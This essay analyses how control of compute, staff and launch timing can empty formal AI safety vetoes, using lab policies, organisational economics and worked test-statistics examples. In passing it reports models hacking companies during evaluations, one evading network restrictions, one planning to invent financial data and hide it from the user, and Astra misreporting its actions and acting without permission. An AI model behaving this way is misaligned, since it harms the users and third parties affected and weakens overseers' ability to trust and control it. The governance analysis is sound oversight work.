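# How control of compute, staff and launch dates can override AI safety authority

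## Who can stop an AI model, and what that power depends on

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or designing biological weapons. These policies cover how staff test a model, what protections a dangerous one needs, and who decides whether the company may keep training it, use it in-house or release it. At some companies, an officer or committee can say no. A formal veto is a written right to stop or delay a model at one of those points.

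Before anyone can use a veto well, somebody has to run tests, read the results and form a judgement. This work, called safety review, needs people, time, access to the model and compute, meaning the specialised chips on which companies train, run and test their models. Reviewers rarely control these resources and depend on top executives and line management (the managers responsible for building and selling the product) to supply them. The same people usually set the launch date.

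The right to decide (formal authority) can be separate from actual influence over what happens (real authority). Sometimes people have the influence without the right. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which relays an Axios report, describes sought-after researchers who push executives toward stronger safety measures. Their influence apparently comes from how badly the companies want to keep them. The reverse case, in which a veto remains on paper but no longer affects decisions, would be more worrying for anyone who relies on the published policies.

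### One model, from plan to release

Astra, an OpenAI model, is a convenient one to follow, because OpenAI published some of its safety findings while development was still going on.

Executives plan how large a model's training run will be, how many chips it will use and roughly which month the model will be released. These plans settle much of what reviewers will have to work with later, since chips promised to training or to customers are not free for tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, covers this stage. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions" and oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources". The policy sets no figure for "sufficient". An earlier version set one for testing: 1% of compute for elicitation, the work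 of drawing out the best a model can do. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 in favour of a general duty to match the effort of a likely attacker, arguing that fixed methods go out of date. That is a fair reason, but a figure also gives an officer something to hold an executive to.

Once training begins, the rules differ considerably between companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires protections against misuse only for external release. Google's developers may keep training a model with dangerous skills, and use it in-house, without these protections, although rules on securing the model against theft still apply.

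In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new standard, however long that took. Her statement describes a default for when review is incomplete, which in this case was that work waited. Safety work on this scale also uses a large share of compute, with Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, putting the overhead of OpenAI's new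 monitoring at about 20%.

The people with the veto rely on testing to learn what a model can do. Google's assessors run "early warning evaluations" before a new model's first external release, and they try to give the model the tools and extra computing power that a real user might give it. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test Astra as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A test with fewer chips or fewer days will therefore tend to find less capability.

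Time matters in the same way. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that one set of evaluations finished three days after a three-month deadline and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. The company judged the risk minimal, said the extra days had improved the tests, and lengthened the interval to six months so that teams would not rush. On 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

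Employees usually use a model before the public does, and outsiders have the least information about this stage, called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its senior safety group. This is weaker than "must", though perhaps a blog post's wording should not be read too closely. OpenAI's May framework covers internal use only in some cases. Google requires deployment safeguards, such as monitoring, for "high-risk" internal use of models that can do advanced AI research. The same rule applies to models that reach a lower threshold, for stealth and awareness of their own situation, unless Google judges them very unlikely to have the propensities that would make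 them dangerous. Internal use that is not high-risk needs no such safeguards. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has written about before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also has a section on the company's review before internal deployment.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He cited no specific case, but the companies have conceded part of his point. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the July test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring used on their public versions when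 they hacked three companies. Both incidents happened during evaluations, where switching off a safeguard can be part of the method. OpenAI now says it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

### Who may stop a release, and who may only advise

Formal rights are clearest at the release stage. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the test results and planned safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. It then recommends to leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership may approve or reject the recommendation, so the group's expertise does not give it a veto.

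The Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's leadership and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024 (*OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*) that OpenAI had given this committee authority to delay launches over safety concerns. The committee then had four members, chaired by Zico Kolter, and company leadership was to brief them on the safety evaluations for major releases. The members therefore learn about a model largely from the executives whose launch they might have to halt.

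The committee appears to have less control over the rules themselves. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for changing the May framework, and the committee sees material changes "for oversight" but has no stated power to approve them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the older Preparedness Framework was being rewritten. In the same month, OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

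Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the training or release plans that depend on it. The officer's duties include approving such decisions, so the officer can presumably refuse. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between the two, or for who appoints or removes the officer.

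Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board, ordinarily learn of the decision afterwards. The exception is when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose similar risks, so that Anthropic's adds little. Both must then approve beforehand. The trust can also ask for an external review of a risk report, and must consent to the choice of reviewer. External reviewers have 30 days to comment, counted from about when the report reaches the board, which is normally after the chief executive and the officer have decided. Their comments can embarrass the company and may influence its next decision, but they do not delay the current one. Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that "embedded evaluators", outsiders who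 are to have access like an employee's, have since begun work there.

At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a Launch Review forum "approves model releases", according to Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026). An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet, complements the forum. The older Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research and projects, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, as one of its two chairs. An "appropriate governance function" may waive the full capability assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a few trusted testers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version of the framework, calls the governance section "thin" and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

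On paper, each company has someone who can refuse a release. Anthropic is the only one where that person is clearly a staff member with specific responsibility for safety, and they share the decision with the chief executive.

### Informal override and its neighbours

Suppose a safety officer with clear authority to veto a launch wants three weeks and a thousand chips to test whether a model can hack into power stations. The executives offer four days and a hundred chips. The shortened tests find nothing alarming, the launch event is already scheduled, and the officer approves the launch. If the full tests would have given the officer grounds to refuse, this is an informal override, meaning a decision about resources, staff, reporting lines or dates that leaves a veto formally intact but stops it from changing outcomes.

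Limiting reviewers' compute, staff or time helps a launch most when reviewers must show danger to stop it, because every test they cannot run then favors release. If developers must instead show that the model is safe, missing tests hold the launch back. Google's framework leans toward making reviewers show danger, because a model counts as acceptable for release if its assessment finds no dangerous capability level. Google softens this with alert thresholds meant to go off before a model reaches the dangerous level. OpenAI has leaned the other way in classifying models, and has treated some as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, as with Astra in August. Even then, someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and a hurried test can overstate how well a safeguard works as easily as it can understate a capability.

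Four other ways of getting past a reviewer look similar from a distance:

- Executives can overrule the reviewer openly. If OpenAI's leadership rejected a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, it would be using a right that the framework grants. There would be a recommendation and a contrary decision, and the board's committee could ask about the gap.
- They can skip a required review. Anthropic's evaluations that ran three days late were a very mild breach of this sort, and a launch with no tests at all would be a gross one. In either case an auditor can compare the conduct with a written requirement.
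- They can persuade the reviewer. Developers add a safeguard, the officer sees evidence that it works and drops the objection. The veto has then done its job, provided that the officer had the means to check the evidence.
- They can rewrite the rule, so that the reviewer no longer has the same grounds for saying no.

Anthropic took the last course in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, effective 24 February, removed that unconditional commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declines to promise the second on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry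 on, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic must still delay a model in two situations. It must hold back a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research, until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty applies only while there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must also delay if every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument and it cannot yet do the same. If a rival releases a comparable model first, Anthropic is no longer obliged to stop developing a dangerous one but is still free to, as it clarified in April. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* overstated the change by reporting that Anthropic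 had said it would not stop in that case.

Holden Karnofsky defended Anthropic's policy change in the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where commenters debated whether such commitments had ever meant that one company would pause alone. Anthropic's own account settles this for its policy, since the previous version committed it to adequate protections "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, but thanked it for admitting this in advance. In a second post on the new policy, he listed the approval rights of executives, the board and the trust among the few parts that matter, and added that Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time.

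Even if the change was wrong, it differs from an informal override. Anthropic announced it, gave reasons and published the new text, so critics could compare it with the old. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer propose such changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so there are people to hold responsible. An informal override, such as executives cutting a test from three weeks to four days, leaves the text of the policy unchanged.

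Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, called its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as a way to force through work that is otherwise hard to "prioritize and resource" because it can conflict with commercial priorities. The company publicly grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. Its policy also sets no minimum number of chips, staff or days for the review that its officer has to sign.

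## Why a right to stop a launch can lose its force

The safety officer who approves a launch after four days of tests is an example of a problem economists have studied in firms since the 1990s. One person can have the right to make a decision while others in effect make it, and whether this happens depends mostly on who knows what.

### Authority follows information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a principal, who has the right to choose a project, and an agent, who looks into the possible projects and proposes one. The two might be a board and its management, or a thesis adviser and her student. At the start, all the projects look alike. One would give the principal her highest profit, B, and one, possibly the same one, would give the agent his highest private benefit, such as a better career or less work. Some projects are so bad that neither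 person would choose one without knowing more.

Both then try to learn what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each can raise that chance by putting in more effort. A principal who learns the facts picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposed. If she learns nothing and the agent has a proposal, she approves it. This is sensible of her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests coincide, and refusing would get her nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

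E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her effort.

With probability E she decides. In the other cases the agent decides and she signs, although her formal right is exactly the same.

In a model launch, the principal is a reviewer with a veto and the agent is the development team. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developers have a worked-out launch plan 80% of the time. If the reviewer learns the facts in 60% of cases, the reviewer approves the developers' plan on trust 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. If the reviewer learns the facts in only 10% of cases, that rises to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

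The principal investigates a project until the benefit of a little more effort, (1 − αe)B, equals the added burden, g′(E). She therefore investigates harder when she has a lot at stake or little reason to trust the agent, and less hard when effort becomes more burdensome, as it does when she is overloaded. If she has m agents, she must divide her attention among them, and the condition becomes (1 − αe)B = g′(mE). Her chance of learning the facts about any one project falls as m rises, as it would for a reviewer who must clear six models in a quarter instead of two.

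Urgency has a similar effect. In this case, Aghion and Tirole assume that the principal can start investigating only when the proposal arrives, and that a better product will replace the proposed one after some date. Every day of investigation costs her a day of profit. She continues only while the chance of learning something, multiplied by what she could still gain from acting on it, exceeds that cost. A short product life leaves little to gain, so she investigates briefly, and if she trusts the agent enough, she approves without investigating at all. AI models are replaced quickly. When OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its predecessor was less than a month old, as Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A launch is also harder to stop when reviewers get involved late, partly because promises to customers raise the cost of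 stopping. Late involvement weakens reviewers even without such promises. For example, outside examiners who get involved only once a thesis is finished usually have to accept it.

Aghion and Tirole argue that overload has a benefit as well as costs, because an agent who expects less interference puts more effort into finding good projects. They conclude that a well-run firm always gives its superiors somewhat too much to supervise. Applied to safety reviewers, this would weaken the case for equipping them well. But Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from cases such as tax evasion and embezzlement, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong and more checking just makes people behave better. Testing an AI model for a danger that the company's policy already defines, such as skill at designing biological weapons, looks more like those cases. It is less clear whether the same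 is true of testing for dangers that nobody has written down yet.

They also find that when interests diverge, an agent volunteers less to a principal who can overrule him, because what he tells her helps her learn enough to do so. A veto may therefore make developers more guarded with reviewers, who then depend more on their own tests. Developers also have influence because they write the launch proposal. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI systems that advise managers, draws on Aghion and Tirole's point that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. An adviser who chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain that authority even where managers still sign off.

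Aghion and Tirole's model needs one substantial change to fit an AI company. Their principal chooses how much effort to put into investigating, but a safety reviewer mostly can't, because the executives who want the launch decide how much compute, staff and time the reviewer gets.

### Authority on loan

Those executives are usually also the reviewer's superiors, so the reviewer may not really have the veto. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) argues that formal authority exists only at the top, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. The subordinate has a decision right only on loan. The boss doesn't take it back because of a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces and that lasts only while breaking it would hurt the boss more later than it would help now.

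Suppose that overruling the safety officer on one launch would gain the chief executive 50, but would lose her the officer's frankness and the staff's trust, which are worth 4 a year to her. At a discount rate of 10%, these are worth 4 / 0.1 = 40, so she overrules. She would let the refusal stand if the launch were worth only 30. Authority that the chief executive can take back is therefore weakest in the biggest decisions, and a record of respected refusals on minor releases is poor evidence that she would respect one on a flagship model. Aghion and Tirole sketch a similar pattern, in which superiors build a reputation for staying out of small matters and keep their power for important ones.

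The two papers disagree about whether anyone can permanently give away the right to make a decision. Aghion and Tirole accept that a contract, a corporate charter or the law can do this, while Baker and colleagues deny that it can happen inside an organisation. Executives at AI companies can take back some safety authority but not all of it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has influence only as long as leadership chooses to listen to it. The board committee above that leadership can also delay a launch, but the executives did not grant that power and cannot revoke it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is between these two cases, because the chief executive would need the board's approval to change the policy that gives the officer a say.

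An executive who openly takes back a reviewer's right to stop a launch visibly breaks an understanding. Cutting the reviewer's test budget probably loses the executive less trust, because the cut has many possible innocent explanations, such as scarce chips or a customer who needed them, and the reviewer may never know whether anyone broke a promise. The two approaches are also linked mathematically, since one restricts what the reviewer may decide and the other restricts what the reviewer can learn. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) compares these two kinds of restriction on an agent and shows that the problems of designing them are generally equivalent, in that solving one solves the other. This does not mean that every budget cut has the same effect as a narrower veto, but it is a reason to doubt policies that protect a reviewer's discretion and leave someone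 else in control of the reviewer's information.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a model has a 10% chance of a serious defect. Releasing a defective model causes a loss of 100 units, and stopping a sound one causes a loss of 20. Releasing a sound model or stopping a defective one causes no loss. The reviewer has a full veto, wants only to minimize expected loss, and knows how good the available test is.

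If the chance of a defect is p, the expected loss is 100p from releasing the model and 20(1 − p) from stopping it. Stopping is better when p exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. If p is 10%, a reviewer with no further evidence approves the release.

With a good test, the reviewer catches 90% of defects and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 are defective and 900 are sound. The test flags 90 of the defective models and 45 of the sound ones, so the chance of a defect after an alarm is 90/135, or 67%, and the reviewer stops the launch. Ten defective models still launch, for a loss of 100 each, and 45 sound ones are held back, for a loss of 20 each. The average loss is 1.9 per model.

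Suppose cuts to chips, staff and testing days then leave a test that catches only 30% of defects and raises false alarms on 20% of sound models. It now flags 30 defective models and 180 sound ones. After an alarm, the chance of a defect is 30/210, or 14%. This is below the threshold, so the reviewer approves even when the alarm goes off, although the written veto is intact and nobody has overruled the reviewer. All 100 defective models reach the public, and the average loss rises to 10. The reviewer is still right to ignore the alarms, because obeying them would give an average loss of 10.6.

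The strength of an alarm as evidence depends on how much more likely it is with a defective model than with a sound one. An alarm must be at least 1.8 times as likely with a defective model to raise the chance of a defect from 1 in 10 to 1 in 6. The ratio is 18 for the good test and 1.5 for the starved test.

Only a severe cut takes the reviewer out of the decision. A moderate cut leads to more stopped launches, which an impatient executive would not want. If the test catches 60% of defects and raises 10% false alarms, the chance of a defect after an alarm is 40%, so the reviewer still stops the launch. Alarms also become slightly more common, rising from 13.5% to 15% of models, because the cut adds more false alarms than it removes genuine ones. The public is still worse off, with an average loss of 5.8.

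The outcome also depends on how likely a defect seemed before the test. If that chance was 20%, the starved test would raise it to 27% after an alarm and lower it to 18% after a clean result. Both are above the threshold, so the reviewer would refuse the launch either way. Starving review helps a launch only when people start by presuming the model is probably fine.

### When developers must show that the model is safe

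Aghion and Tirole mention a remedy in a footnote. A principal who knows nothing about the possible projects still has some power if one of them would do her real harm and the agent can show her verifiable facts about it. She can hold up the agent's plan by refusing to sign until the agent has ruled out the harmful project.

In the example, this rule could forbid release unless the chance of a defect is below 2%. Of the 865 models that get a clean result from the good test, 10 are defective, or 1.2%, so a model with that result can be released. Of the 790 that get a clean result from the starved test, 70 are defective, or 8.9%, so a model with that result can't be. The cut in resources that guaranteed the launch under the old rule therefore blocks it under this one.

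| | Good test | Starved test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a defect after an alarm | 67% | 14% |
| Chance of a defect after a clean result | 1.2% | 8.9% |
| Reviewer must show danger: share of models released | 86.5% | 100% |
| Average loss | 1.9 | 10 |
| Developers must show safety: share of models released | 86.5% | 0% |
| Average loss | 1.9 | 18 |

When a launch goes ahead unless reviewers show it is unsafe, executives who want to launch gain from underfunding review. Reversing the burden of proof means the launch can't go ahead until it is shown to be safe. The main attraction of this change is that it gives those executives a reason to fund review, whatever their character.

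However, with the starved test, the average loss under the new rule is 18, which is worse than releasing everything, because the company shelves 900 sound models to keep back 100 bad ones. A reviewer who weighed the losses as given would release a model with an 8.9% chance of being defective. A 2% limit makes sense on those grounds only if a defective release causes a loss of about 980 instead of 100. That may be right for the worst dangers, but the limit has to come from a judgement about harm, which people will dispute.

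A safety case is a report that would meet this burden by arguing from evidence that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that AI developers write them too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses thephrase "acceptably safe". Phrases like these leave open where the 2% should be, and a company that sets its own limit can choose whatever level its tests happen to reach.

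OpenAI moved some way towards this rule in the second half of 2026. In August it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until it had more evidence that the model was aligned, meaning that it did what people intended. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. It describes full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. By November OpenAI was reporting that its new requirements slow releases.

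OpenAI's monitoring uses a small version of the rule. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Having too few investigators would therefore lead to more pauses. But the rule applies only after an alert, so if OpenAI cut the monitoring itself, there would be fewer alerts and work would continue.

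The example also shows two gaps in the reversed rule. First, the rule depends on the starting estimate. If somebody persuades the reviewer that such models have a 2% chance of a defect instead of 10%, a clean result from the starved test lowers it to 1.8% and the reviewer releases the model. The dispute then shifts from test budgets to how likely a defect was before testing, which is a much easier argument for the developers to make. Second, the rule assumes that reviewers know how weak their test is. If they mistake the starved test for the good one, they will take a clean result to mean a 1.2% chance of a defect when the chance is really 8.9%, and will release 79% of the models. A reversed burden therefore protects the public only if someone also checks the quality of the tests.

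### The argument, premise by premise

Stated in general terms, the case that executives can empty a veto runs like this:

1. Reviewers need evidence to stop a launch.
2. Producing the evidence takes resources, such as chips, staff and time.
3. Executives decide how much of these reviewers get.
4. So executives can change which launches go ahead without contesting anyone's right to stop them.

Under the published policies, reviewers more or less need evidence to stop a launch. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, describes policies that halt development or deployment when a developer's protections are too weak for the risk, and that rely on tests designed to bring out everything a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for systems that reach the "High" level of capability, so the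 duty begins when a system is found to have reached that level.

But companies can also start by suspecting that a model is dangerous. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk. By OpenAI's account, its pause on Astra work the following August also rested on a suspicion. An officer with a veto could in principle refuse on a hunch too, but on Baker and colleagues' account, every refusal without grounds makes the boss value the officer's judgement less, and an officer who does it often will probably soon lose the veto. The premise is therefore true where a company presumes that a model is safe, but much weaker where it presumes danger.

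Some evidence takes few resources to gather. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. It also includes a reply from Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness there, that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". If machines can run the same test in a tenth of the time, the shorter review is long enough. But reviewers would need resources to check whether machines can do that.

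Reviewers can also use other people's findings. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) restates an old point from the study of organisations, that the unit that gathers information need not be the one that decides. Developers routinely test their own models, and a reviewer with access to the results has a lot of information from the start, although the developers choose what to test for.

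Accidents also provide evidence. In September 2026 a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The incident prompted that stop, not a scheduled review. A few days earlier, OpenAI had published six reports of misbehaving models to give outsiders something to judge by. One described a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases did not show how often such things happen, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The reviewer in the example needs to know how often they happen. Accidents also tend to happen after a veto would have been most useful.

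Money and chips alone don't make a right to stop a launch effective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people who approve the actions of AI systems need competence and a practical ability to refuse, as well as information and time.

Executives' control over resources is currently the premise with the fewest exceptions. Anthropic's officer oversees the allocation of resources but works with a chief executive who runs the whole company. Outside evaluators with their own budgets weaken that control, and some laws might too. However, outsiders tend to have the opposite problem from the reviewer's, in that they could learn a great deal about a model but have no power to stop its launch. For example, OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, evaluate the most capable models but not approve or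 block them, as Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

The conclusion follows from these premises if "can" means "it is possible". It doesn't follow that every cut helps a launch, as the moderately weakened test showed. It also doesn't follow that executives who make cuts intend to bypass anyone. In the example, the reviewer approves the same launches whether executives schemed to withhold the chips or there was a shortage.

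A more serious reply is that executives who starve review also deprive themselves of information they need, since they have to live with a defective model after its release. In the example, if the company bore every cost itself, the good test would reduce its average loss from 10 to 1.9, so it should be willing to pay up to 8.1 per model for it. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Suppose the company bears the full 20 when it shelves a sound model, but only x of the 100 when it releases a defective one. Under the old rule, its average loss is then 0.1x with the starved test and 0.9 + 0.01x with the good one. Even if the good test is free, it is better for the company only if x is more than 10. A company that expects to bear less than a tenth of the damage therefore does better with the starved test.

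So the reply should hold best for defects that customers notice, and OpenAI's recent conduct fits this fairly well. In a Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company did not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α was high, and executives had commercial reasons to want the test results too. After the very public Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also put more computing power into understanding how its systems reason and act, The Free Press Journal reported. Neither case shows what a company does about a danger that would mainly harm strangers,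 or do most of its harm years later.

A superior can even benefit from staying uninformed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws this point from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a principal who stays uninformed can believably promise not to intervene, so the agent works harder. An executive who wants developers to move quickly therefore has some reason to stay uninformed. But executives rarely keep themselves as uninformed as they keep the reviewer, because the developers report to them and will usually mention a problem that threatens the product.

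## Compute: what reviewers cannot find out without chips

Testing a model means running it on chips. A short question takes very little chip time. A long agent task, in which the model works for hours with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, takes much more, and reviewers have to repeat it because the same model can act differently each time. Elicitation requires more runs because reviewers try many instructions, tools and lengths of reasoning.

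Monitoring uses chips for as long as a model is running. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* describes OpenAI's system, in which detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to increasingly powerful AI agents. OpenAI requires this for reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra. The overhead of about 20% reported in Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors and depends heavily on the workload, so it doesn't mean that the company spends a fifth of its chips on safety.

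Alignment research also needs chips, mainly to train and study experimental models. An executive who cuts the compute for review can change this month's decision, while cutting the compute for research mostly weakens later reviews, because reviewers will have worse tests and know less about how good those tests are. Researchers can measure how good a test is by building defects into a model on purpose and counting how many the test finds.

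### Rare failures take many runs

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its runs, such as deleting files that a user told it to protect. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)^n. A reviewer who sees no failures can ask how high p could be before such a clean record would be surprising. By the usual convention, surprising means a chance below 5%, so the limit comes from

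(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean runs, the reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 runs. After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is only 1 in 100. The 95% means that if the true rate were at the limit, the same number of runs would all be clean one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely failures seemed before testing.

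Both limits are loose for a popular product. If a model fails once in 1,000 runs and people run it a million times a day, it fails 1,000 times a day. Tightening the limit tenfold takes ten times as many test runs, each priced in the table at an assumed $100.

| Clean runs | Failure rate ruled out | Chance of missing a model that fails once in 1,000 runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 74% | $30,000 |
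| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | $300,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | almost 0 | $3 million |

These sums cover one behaviour in one version of a model. Testing 20 behaviours in five successive versions would cost a hundred times as much, or $30 million with 3,000 runs per test. A run can also cost far more than $100. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of about $3,000 per task when OpenAI ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. At that price, 300 runs would cost $900,000 and 3,000 would cost $9 million.

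With a smaller compute budget, reviewers are more likely to miss a bad model and let it launch. Suppose 10% of models have a defect that makes them fail once in 1,000 runs on average, while sound models never fail. A test of 3,000 runs catches 95% of the defective models, and a test of 300 runs catches 26%. A single failure proves the defect in either test, so the reviewer stops the launch whenever one appears. The shorter test therefore lowers the share of launches stopped from 9.5% to 2.6%. Unlike in the earlier example, a weaker test adds no false alarms, so every cut in the number of runs makes a launch more likely.

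Under the reversed burden of proof, which limits the chance of a defect to 2%, the shorter test would block the launch instead. A clean result from 3,000 runs lowers that chance from 10% to about 0.5%, but a clean result from 300 runs lowers it only to 7.6%.

The safety officer who asked for a thousand chips for three weeks and got a hundred for four days can gather far less evidence. If each run takes one chip eight hours, the officer asked for enough compute for 63,000 runs and received enough for 1,200. If no run failed, 63,000 runs would rule out failure rates above 1 in 21,000, but 1,200 runs would rule out only rates above 1 in 400.

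A failure during testing also requires runs that nobody planned. One failure in 300 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54. The reviewer has to run the test many more times to find out whether the problem is very rare or fairly common, and somebody has to release more chips for this at short notice.

The 3/n rule can make a test look better than it is. Three thousand repetitions of one task reveal little about other tasks, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Reviewers can sometimes avoid thousands of runs by putting the model in situations that provoke the failure, or by examining its internal activity for warning signs. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 ordinary runs might occur once in 20 in those situations, and 60 clean runs would be enough to rule out that higher rate. Finding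 such situations takes research, and someone still has to judge what the results mean for ordinary use.

### Testing the best models is getting more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues combined AI model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how much text the models read and wrote during three benchmarks, or standard tests. The benchmarks covered science (GPQA-Diamond), mathematics (AIME) and software engineering (SWE-bench Verified).

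Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the best models were larger and did more reasoning before answering. For example, if computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

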